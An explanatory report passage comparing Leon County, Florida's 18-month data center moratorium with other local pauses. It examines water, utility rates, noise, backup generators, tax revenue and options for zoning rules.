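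The House's companion to the 2026 data center law would have required large data centers to use reclaimed water where a suitable supply reached the property line and was practical to use. Any that asked for at least 100,000 gallons a day would also have had to submit a detailed account of their water use and a conservation plan. For a 50-megawatt data center, that threshold is about a third of a liter per kilowatt-hour. A data center that relied on evaporation for much of the year would use more than that, while one with a sealed system probably wouldn't. County staff could use a similar cutoff even if the state doesn't require it.

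### Would other customers' bills go up or down?

A large data center could raise or lower other customers' rates, depending on whether it pays more than it costs to serve. A utility has large fixed costs for power plants, lines and substations, which it recovers through everybody's rates. If a new customer helps cover those costs and adds few new ones, the others have less to pay. If the utility has to build a lot for that customer and recovers only part of the money from it, the others pay the rest.

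Suppose, using invented figures, that a data center paid the city utility $15 million a year beyond the cost of its fuel. If connecting it added $5 million a year in other costs, the utility would come out $10 million ahead and could cut the average bill of its 124,000 customers by about $80 a year. If serving it took new generators and lines costing $25 million a year, the utility would be $10 million behind, and the average bill would rise by about $80 a year. If the data center then closed while the utility was still paying for the equipment, the remaining customers could owe the full $25 million a year, or about $200 each, unless the utility found another buyer for the power.

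A large data center can also raise a utility's average fuel cost. A utility usually runs its cheapest plants first, so the new load may push it to run more expensive ones or buy power from neighboring utilities. Customers who share that average cost would then pay somewhat more, even if the data center had paid for all the new power lines.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether data centers raise household bills, and most of it concerns forecasts and rates rather than measured changes in those bills. MediaJustice argues that bills rise as data centers arrive. In South Carolina, it expects data centers to account for 65% to 70% of all new energy use, and it says Google received a rate less than half of what households pay. Very large customers are cheaper to serve per kilowatt-hour because they take power at high voltage and don't need miles of neighborhood lines, so Google's lower rate would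 mean that households subsidize it only if the discount is bigger than those savings.

Virginia's legislative research commission compared the power plants and lines the state would need with and without data center growth. It found that building enough for unconstrained demand would be difficult, according to Prince William County's *JLARC Report Summary* (2024). Virginia has far more data centers than Florida, so the finding is a warning about many large projects at once, and one 50-megawatt customer in Tallahassee wouldn't have the same effect.

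Officials in LaGrange, Georgia, welcomed a data center on a former industrial site partly because it would be a "high utility user", according to GPB's *Why LaGrange residents are concerned about incoming data center Project Pegasus* (2025). The site's previous occupant had been the city's biggest utility customer, and one official expected the data center to use several times as much. More sales can mean more money for the city, but the data center hadn't opened, so its effect on bills was still a prediction.

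#### Florida's price protections have a gap in Leon County

The state's new pricing rules for large load customers would probably not protect customers of Tallahassee's utility or Talquin. The final law put those rules in chapter 366 of the Florida Statutes, whose general definition of a public utility excludes city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives. Leon residents who worry about being "on the hook" for a new power plant therefore can't rely on the state to prevent it.

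The city commission and Talquin's elected board would have to write their own protections. The House analysis lists several they could copy besides take-or-pay contracts. A customer can pay for new lines up front and perhaps get some of the money back over time. It can also post a financial guarantee and sign a long contract with a fee for leaving early. The guarantee and the long contract matter most if a data center closes before the utility has paid off its equipment.

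The county commission can't impose these terms because it doesn't set rates for the city utility or Talquin. It might be able to require a developer to show a signed power agreement before staff approve the site plan. The city utility told regulators that data center growth would need "heightened risk mitigation" to keep its service reliable and affordable. Neither utility is known to have a special rate for large data centers.

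### Noise and backup generators

Data centers make noise all day and night, mainly from fans and chillers. Palm Beach County staff called noise a significant impact and said new rules might require sound studies. They published no decibel readings, and none exist for a 50-megawatt data center in Leon County because nobody has built one there.

Sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a chiller measured at 65 decibels from 100 feet away would be at about 53 from 400 feet. But doubling the number of identical machines adds about 3 decibels, and a large data center may have dozens. Trees, walls and weather also affect the noise level. A limit on total noise at the property line is more useful than a fixed minimum distance, and it should cover low-pitched hum, which common decibel measurements tend to underweight.

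Backup generators are louder but rarely run. An 80-megawatt data center proposed in Santa Clara, California, would have 33 diesel generators in case its publicly owned utility lost power, according to the California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center*. At the same ratio, a 50-megawatt center would have about 21. Operators test generators regularly, so neighbors would hear them and breathe some exhaust even in a year without outages.

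Hurricanes make backup power more important in Tallahassee than in Santa Clara. Large diesel generators burn around 70 gallons an hour for each megawatt, so carrying the full 50 megawatts would take about 84,000 gallons a day. In a three-day outage after a storm, the data center would need about 250,000 gallons while hospitals and gas stations were also waiting for fuel. The county could ask how much fuel the site would store, and whether the operator would shut down most of its servers in a long outage.

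### Jobs and tax revenue

Construction brings the most jobs, but they end when the building is finished, and some go to specialists from out of town. Once open, a data center employs technicians, security guards and maintenance workers, but not many for the size of the investment. Officials in LaGrange listed the "low number of high-paying jobs" as an advantage, reasoning that fewer new workers would put less pressure on the schools.

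Columbus State University's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development* covers a $5.2 billion project in Columbus, Georgia. It separates the effects of construction, equipment purchases and operation, which is useful for interpreting a developer's job estimate. Servers account for a large part of many projects' cost, but most of that money goes to manufacturers elsewhere. The study's results are projections, so Leon's staff can't use them to establish how many people a finished data center employs. Payroll records from one that has been open for several years would be much better evidence.

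Tax revenue is a stronger argument for a data center than jobs. The former industrial site in LaGrange had produced about $900,000 a year in property tax for the county, and officials there expect the data center to produce millions. That would be a large gain from a property that needs few public services apart from power and water.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer for Leon. The Bartow County campus would cost $4.5 billion for 432 megawatts, or a little over $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 50-megawatt data center would cost about $520 million. If all of that were taxable, an illustrative tax rate of $8 per $1,000 of value would bring in about $4.2 million a year. Tax breaks would reduce that revenue, and expensive AI servers could increase it if the developer's $4.5 billion figure leaves them out.

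But the revenue wouldn't stay level. Florida counties tax business equipment as well as land and buildings, and servers lose value quickly. Equipment worth $300 million in its first year would yield $2.4 million at the same rate. Unless the operator replaced it, that equipment would yield only $480,000 once its value fell to $60 million. A county that used the early payments for permanent spending could later face a budget shortfall.

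In the unincorporated area, the benefits and risks of a data center might also go to different governments. The county would collect property tax on it, but if the site were in the city utility's territory, Tallahassee would receive the electricity revenue and have to find the extra generating capacity. The two governments would need to agree on a project before either could tell whether it was a good deal for residents.

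## How does Leon's pause compare with others, and what happened after those?

Leon County's 18-month pause has the longest fixed term among the Florida pauses whose terms are public, and its 50-megawatt threshold allows projects that many other counties would stop. When Pasco County's commissioners adopted a moratorium in July, a member of their planning staff counted 25 other counties and two cities in Florida that had enacted a halt or were considering one, according to *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers* (Cotey, 2026).

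The list of ten pauses that Palm Beach County staff drew up the same month is a good starting point, but it contains mistakes. It includes Leon three months too early and shows a one-year pause for Jackson County, west of Tallahassee. Jackson's commissioners actually voted unanimously to ban all data center infrastructure from June 23 (Vuxta, 2026, *Data centers in Jackson County are officially banned*).

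An ordinance posted by Walton County, farther west, permanently prohibits large load customers, "specifically including all Data Centers", in every zoning district and allows no variances. The list instead shows a one-year pause with a 50-megawatt threshold. The ordinance's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers data centers below 50 megawatts.

Leaving out those two bans, and adding later votes, gives this picture:

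| Place | Approved in 2026 | Length | Size threshold | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus County | Spring | 1 year | None | Unanimous |
| Clay County | June | 1 year | None | Unclear |
| Hernando County | June 23 | 1 year | "Large-scale", figure unclear | 4-0 |
| Lake County | Summer, extended October 27 | Through June 2027 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sarasota County | July 8 | 1 year | 50 MW | Unclear |
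| Pasco County | July | 1 year | 2.5 MW | Unanimous |
| City of Lakeland | July | 1 year | 50 MW | Unclear |
| DeSoto County | July 28 | 1 year | None reported | 4-0, one recusal |
| Santa Rosa County | July | 1 year | "Large-scale", figure unclear | Unclear |
| Flagler County | August 3 | 1 year | None | Unanimous |
| Palm Beach County | September 24 | 1 year | 50 MW | Unanimous |
| **Leon County** | **October 13** | **18 months** | **50 MW (very likely)** | **Unanimous** |
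| Orange County | December 1 | 1 year | None in the draft | Unclear |
| Bay County | By July | 6 months | 5 MW | Unclear |
| Holmes County | By July | 1 year | 50 MW | Unclear |
| Nassau County | By July | 1 year | None | Unclear |
| Miami-Dade County | By July | Until new rules pass | None | Unclear |

The last four rows come only from the Palm Beach list, so they deserve some caution. The local outlet LkldNow reported that Lakeland approved its pause, and the final vote was planned for July 20. The newest entry is Orange County, which includes Orlando. Schueler (2026), in *Orange County approves 12-month moratorium on data centers*, reported that county staff will use the time to study the effects of data centers and write long-term rules.

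Several other counties were still deciding at last report. Volusia County's council was due to vote on October 20 on a permanent ban, according to WFTV's *Volusia County decides on ban for large-scale AI data centers* (2026). Manatee County had tentatively scheduled hearings on a pause for September 22 and October 6, according to Business Observer's *Manatee County moves toward data center moratorium*. It is unclear what either county decided, or whether Wakulla County, Leon's southern neighbor, adopted the ban its commissioners ordered in June.

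Walton County started in nearly the same position as Leon but chose a ban instead of a temporary pause. Walton's planners had found that the county's zoning neither expressly allowed nor disallowed data centers. No company was known to have applied when Commissioner Danny Glidewell asked for an ordinance on May 26, according to Mid Bay News' *Walton Officials Push for Urgent Ban on Data Centers*. Commissioners hurried because, according to the ordinance, they feared that the state might later take away their power over data centers, and they wanted a ban in place that might survive such a change. A temporary pause offers much less of that protection because it will expire.

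Walton's commissioners also declared an emergency to pass their ban. That could give a challenger a procedural argument that would be harder to make against Leon, where commissioners held the usual two hearings.

### What gets through at 50 megawatts

A 40-megawatt data center could apply for approval in Leon today. In Pasco, it would be 16 times over the limit.

Pasco's threshold has already stopped a real project. A developer wanted to build a data center at a site called Double Branch, near Interstate 75 and State Road 52, and told commissioners at two meetings that it would draw only 19.9 megawatts. The developer asked for an exception for smaller facilities. The commissioners instead lowered their exemption from 10 megawatts to 2.5, and the planning director confirmed that the project "cannot proceed", Cotey reported. (The 10-megawatt version would have stopped it too.)

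In Leon, the same project would go through ordinary review under a code with no rules for data centers. Tallahassee's city utility can add only about 21 megawatts of summer load in 2026 before it breaks its reserve rule, so one 19.9-megawatt customer would use nearly all of that room. The 50-megawatt threshold therefore exempts some projects that would significantly affect the local power supply.

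It also gives developers a reason to propose projects just under the limit. In July, Palm Beach County's commissioners rejected Project Tango, a data center whose developer had requested 600 megawatts. The developers can return with a smaller version while the moratorium is in effect, according to Vero Patriot's *Palm Beach County Commission Gives Final Approval To One-Year Moratorium* (2026). To stay below 50 megawatts, they would have to cut the project to less than a twelfth of its original size, which may not be worthwhile. A developer planning 80 megawatts would find the cut much easier.

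Palm Beach County will add up the power use across an entire site instead of judging each parcel separately, which makes it harder to split a big project into small ones (Brutus, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt*). It is unclear whether Leon will do the same. If it doesn't, a company with two adjoining parcels could try to file for 45 megawatts on each.

Flagler County, on the Atlantic coast, avoided these problems by dropping the threshold. Its draft covered "large-scale" data centers and large load customers until Commissioner Andy Dance asked at the final hearing to strike those words. Dance argued that staff would be studying every type of data center and might need different rules for each, according to the Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

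One drawback of the broader wording is that it can delay a small building that stores a phone company's equipment, which is roughly what Tallahassee's four data centers are. It also weakens a county's legal position, because the 2026 data center law protects local powers only at 50 megawatts and above. Leon gave up some coverage for a stronger legal position, which was probably sensible because no projects between 2.5 and 50 megawatts were known to be waiting.

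Pauses also differ in which applications they stop. Citrus County froze rezoning applications, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze*, so a company whose land already has suitable zoning may still be able to proceed. Pasco froze rezonings, site plans and building permits.

None of these county pauses applies inside a city that controls its own land use. While Flagler County was finishing its moratorium, the city of Palm Coast, inside the county, approved a cable landing station for DC Blox. The county commission's chair, Leann Pennington, publicly wished that Palm Coast would join the county in doing research first. Leon's pause likewise does not apply in Tallahassee.

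### One year or 18 months?

Lawyers for several Florida counties have advised limiting moratoriums to one year. Safuto's *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium* reports that Hernando County's attorney, Jon Jouben, told commissioners that an outright ban would be a taking under the Harris Act, the state's property rights law, but a moratorium of a year or less would not. Pasco's attorney, Jeffrey Steinsnyder, said a moratorium could legally last only a year, though commissioners could extend it in increments. DeSoto's commissioners followed their attorney's recommendation of one year after their planning commission had asked for two.

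Steinsnyder's advice is stricter than the Harris Act, which doesn't rule out longer pauses. But it is a fair sign of the limit cautious county attorneys would set, and Leon's pause exceeds that limit. Miami-Dade is even more legally exposed if its pause really has no end date.

The extra time is useful, though, because SB 180's freeze on stricter local rules lasts until October 1, 2027. Counted from the final votes, Hernando's pause will end in June 2027, those in Sarasota, Pasco and DeSoto in July, and Flagler's in August. Palm Beach's will end around September 24, about a week before the freeze does. Unless those counties extend their pauses, they will have to adopt any stricter rules during the freeze and hope a court agrees that the data center law allows it. Orange County's pause will outlast the freeze by about two months, and Leon's by a little over six.

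A one-year pause with an extension could last as long as an 18-month pause, and it would force commissioners to check after a year whether their staff had made progress. DeSoto Commissioner Elton Langford took this view, saying that if the county wasn't ready when the year ended, "we can extend it," according to Suncoast Searchlight. But an extension needs its own hearings and vote, and a county that starts that process late could have a gap in which companies can file.

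Some residents wanted a much longer pause. Angela Rene Camenzuli asked Pasco's commissioners for three to five years, telling them that a buyer had "aggressively" approached her family about selling their 100-acre farm for a data center. Another speaker expected the worldwide rush for sites to take about that long to settle. A pause of 18 months is hardly better than 12 for outlasting the boom, because a developer with patient investors can buy land now and wait, but three years would be hard to justify to a judge if the purpose is to write rules.

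Okaloosa County, between Walton and Santa Rosa, tried to regulate data centers without a pause. Its commissioners voted unanimously to have staff develop a full set of rules within 60 days, according to Get The Coast's *Okaloosa County to begin developing a regulatory framework for data centers*. This avoids the legal questions about moratoriums, but not those about stricter rules under SB 180. A developer could also apply before the rules are in place, and staff have little time to study aquifers, substations and low-frequency noise.

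### What happened to projects already under way

Leon had no known project to deal with. Other counties did, and their pauses treated those projects very differently.

DeSoto's commissioners let a pending project continue. In March, four months before the moratorium, they rezoned 34 acres at a decommissioned power plant for the developer, DCIP Group. The company then applied to rezone more than 800 additional acres, and it says it hopes eventually to build more than a dozen data centers on 1,300 acres. The planning commission recommended that the moratorium cover pending applications, but the county commissioners followed their attorney's advice to exempt them. The largest known proposal in the county can therefore still go ahead, while new applicants have to wait.

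Citrus County's pause also spared a pending project, but the applicant withdrew it after strong opposition from residents. County officials announced the withdrawal on June 23 and said the proposal could have brought a data center to the county, according to Espy (2026), in *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*. The proposal was very likely the Deltona Corporation's request to rezone nearly 800 acres for an industrial park, which the county's attorneys had said the pause wouldn't stop. Espy described the debate as over only "for now", but if the company files again for a data center during the pause, it will presumably count as a new applicant and have to wait.

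Pasco took the toughest approach by making its moratorium retroactive to May 27, the day it first advertised the hearing. That removes the incentive to rush in an application between the notice and the vote. A similar clause would have been useful in Leon if a company had applied while the ordinance was pending.

Orange County's draft pause exempted data centers the county had already approved, so construction of one in Eatonville, just north of Orlando, will continue, according to WFTV's *New data center applications face possible 12-month delay in Orange County* (2026). Lakeland kept its moratorium separate from Project Swan, the proposal that started the debate there, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Lakeland begins drafting one-year moratorium for large-scale data centers*.

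Of these projects, Double Branch is the only one that a pause clearly stopped. Ordinary zoning procedure stopped Project Tango, and the applicant in Citrus gave up. A moratorium mostly affects future projects. People who want to defeat a project already in review usually have to do it at the rezoning or site plan hearing.

### What followed pauses elsewhere

Leon's vote was a small part of a national movement. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on hyperscale data centers, and on July 27 Hillsboro, a tech hub outside Portland, became the first place in Oregon to pause them, according to S&P Global. On November 3, three weeks after Leon's final vote, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures proposing various restrictions on data center construction, by a CNBC count that Political Wire cites in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly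 Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results don't represent national opinion, but they are consistent with Gallup's finding that most Americans oppose a data center in their area.

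It is too early to know how Florida's pauses will turn out, since nearly all of them began in the past seven months. Some places acted earlier or have already taken a second step, and they show several ways a pause can end. But these are places that made the news or that an advocacy group picked as examples, so nobody can use them to work out how often pauses succeed.

#### Extensions

The most common next step among these places was to extend the pause. Lake County, west of Orlando, was one of three Florida counties that moved 12-month moratoriums forward on June 23, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day* (2026). On October 27, its commissioners approved a six-month extension through June 2027, according to WDBO's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026). The two reports are not quite consistent, because a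 12-month pause from June 2026 would have lasted until June 2027 without an extension. Most likely the commissioners shortened the pause to about six months before adopting it.

Lake's pause now ends after the next session of the Florida Legislature. An unnamed commissioner worried in a statement that lawmakers might limit local control, and said that most colleagues preferred to continue the pause for now rather than adopt "a complete & total ban".

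Lexington, Kentucky, passed its moratorium unanimously on June 9, 2026, the same day Caban made his proposal in Leon. On October 8 the council voted 11-0 to extend it to October 31, 2027, according to Lexington (2026). Together, the two votes created a pause of nearly 17 months, close to Leon's 18. The council also advanced a zoning change that would remove "computer and data processing centers" from the main uses allowed in several zones, and it asked its planning commission to consider a special data center zone.

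In DeKalb County, Georgia, next to Atlanta, commissioners voted 5-2 in June to extend their data center pause by 100 days, to September 30, while they reviewed proposed rules on location, design and environmental impact, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026). It is unclear what they did when the extension ran out.

Prince George's County, Maryland, near Washington, passed a six-month pause in September 2025. That November, a task force recommended community input, agreements on benefits for residents, and zoning that keeps data centers away from neighborhoods and sensitive land. According to Spotlight PA (2026), the county then passed another moratorium resolution, which grew out of the task force's work. Leon's commissioners could likewise receive their staff's recommendations on time in 2027 and still decide they need more time.

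#### New rules

Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, is the clearest case of a pause that led to permanent rules. It began its pause in December 2025. On March 3, 2026, after about 10 hours of meetings, the mayor and commissioners extended it to June 5, and on April 7 they adopted new zoning rules, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

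That took about four months, less than a quarter of the time Leon has given itself. But the commissioners weren't satisfied, and on the day they adopted the rules, they asked their planning commission to draft several more. Leon's staff could also work in two stages, having basic protections ready as soon as SB 180 allows them and leaving the harder questions for later. There isn't yet much evidence of how well Athens's rules work, because nobody has built a data center under them.

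#### A ban above a certain size

Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute, which doesn't date either step. The ban is permanent but slightly looser than the pause, which would have delayed a 10,000-square-foot building that the ban doesn't cover.

A data center of 12,500 square feet would use about 2.6 megawatts if it had the same ratio of floor space to power as the campus planned in Bartow County, Georgia. Groton's ban therefore covers nearly everything that Pasco's pause does, and far more than Leon's.

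### What kinds of rules could Leon choose from?

Leon's staff have to turn general worries about water, power and noise into requirements that a reviewer can check on a site plan. Other governments have already tried or are drafting several kinds of such requirements.

Lexington's proposed zone would give data centers their own zoning category. If the zone started with no land in it, elected officials would have to vote on a rezoning before any company could build. A similar zone in Leon would answer Commissioner Maddox's question about where data centers should go. It could also require a change to the comprehensive plan that the county shares with Tallahassee.

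Lexington's code prohibits any use that isn't listed for a zone, so taking data centers off the list would keep them out of that zone, at least as the main use of a property. In Leon, deleting or omitting a use would have the same effect only if the county's code prohibits unlisted uses just as clearly.

Athens-Clarke's commissioners asked for a rule that would keep data centers at least 500 feet from any property line. A one-story, 50-megawatt data center of 243,000 square feet would need about five and a half acres if it filled the whole lot, but about 51 acres if the building were square and had 500 feet of open land on every side. A square 12,500-square-foot building with the same open land would need about 28 acres. A fixed distance therefore requires the most extra land, relative to building size, for small data centers. It also pushes all data centers toward rural land, where the county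 may least want to extend power lines and pipes. A distance that increases with the size of the project would avoid some of these problems.

Palm Beach's staff are considering distances from homes and schools instead, along with noise limits. Measuring from the nearest house lets a developer use the edge of a site that borders a highway or a warehouse. But it gives less protection to a neighbor's empty lot if somebody later wants to build a home there.

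The Athens rules require closed-loop cooling, which recycles water on site instead of drawing steadily on the public supply. They also require any data center over 5 megawatts to have clean energy on its own land, such as solar panels. A rule like that needs to set a minimum amount, or a company could comply with a few panels on the roof. But requiring a data center to generate all its power on site would be close to a ban, since even the two solar farms at Tallahassee's airport fall far short of what a 50-megawatt data center needs.

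A limit on floor space like Groton's is easy to enforce because anyone can measure a building, while a limit in megawatts depends on a forecast that usually comes from the applicant. But floor space is a poor guide to electricity demand over the long run, since operators keep fitting more powerful equipment into the same room. The county could set both limits and apply whichever a project reaches first. Athens-Clarke's planners are also working on a limit to how closely data centers can cluster, which would address cases where several medium-sized projects each pass review but together overload a substation.

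**Disclosure.** Athens-Clarke asked for plans showing how much energy and water a data center will use, and for companies to reveal who gets priority when power is short. In Palm Beach, commissioners discovered they didn't know who was behind Project Tango. "I think it's important who owns the damn thing," Commissioner Sachs said, according to Brutus. Staff there warned that a local rule forcing owners to identify themselves immediately might conflict with the state law that lets companies keep their plans confidential for up to a year. A county could probably reduce the conflict by asking for the owner's name only when a company files for zoning approval, though the state's confidentiality might still apply then.

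Palm Beach and Athens-Clarke are considering rules that would require a company to commit in advance to removing heavy machinery and cleaning up the property when its data center shuts. A bankrupt company might be unable to keep that commitment, so the rule would need a bond or other money set aside before construction. Pasco added electronic waste disposal to its conditions for any future agreements. This matters throughout a data center's life because operators replace their servers every few years.

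Leon doesn't have to pay for all of this research itself. Palm Beach expects to pay a consulting firm up to about $200,000 to help write its rules, Vero Patriot reported. If Palm Beach keeps to its schedule, the consultant's work should be public by September 2027, shortly before or around the time Leon's staff must submit their own recommendations.
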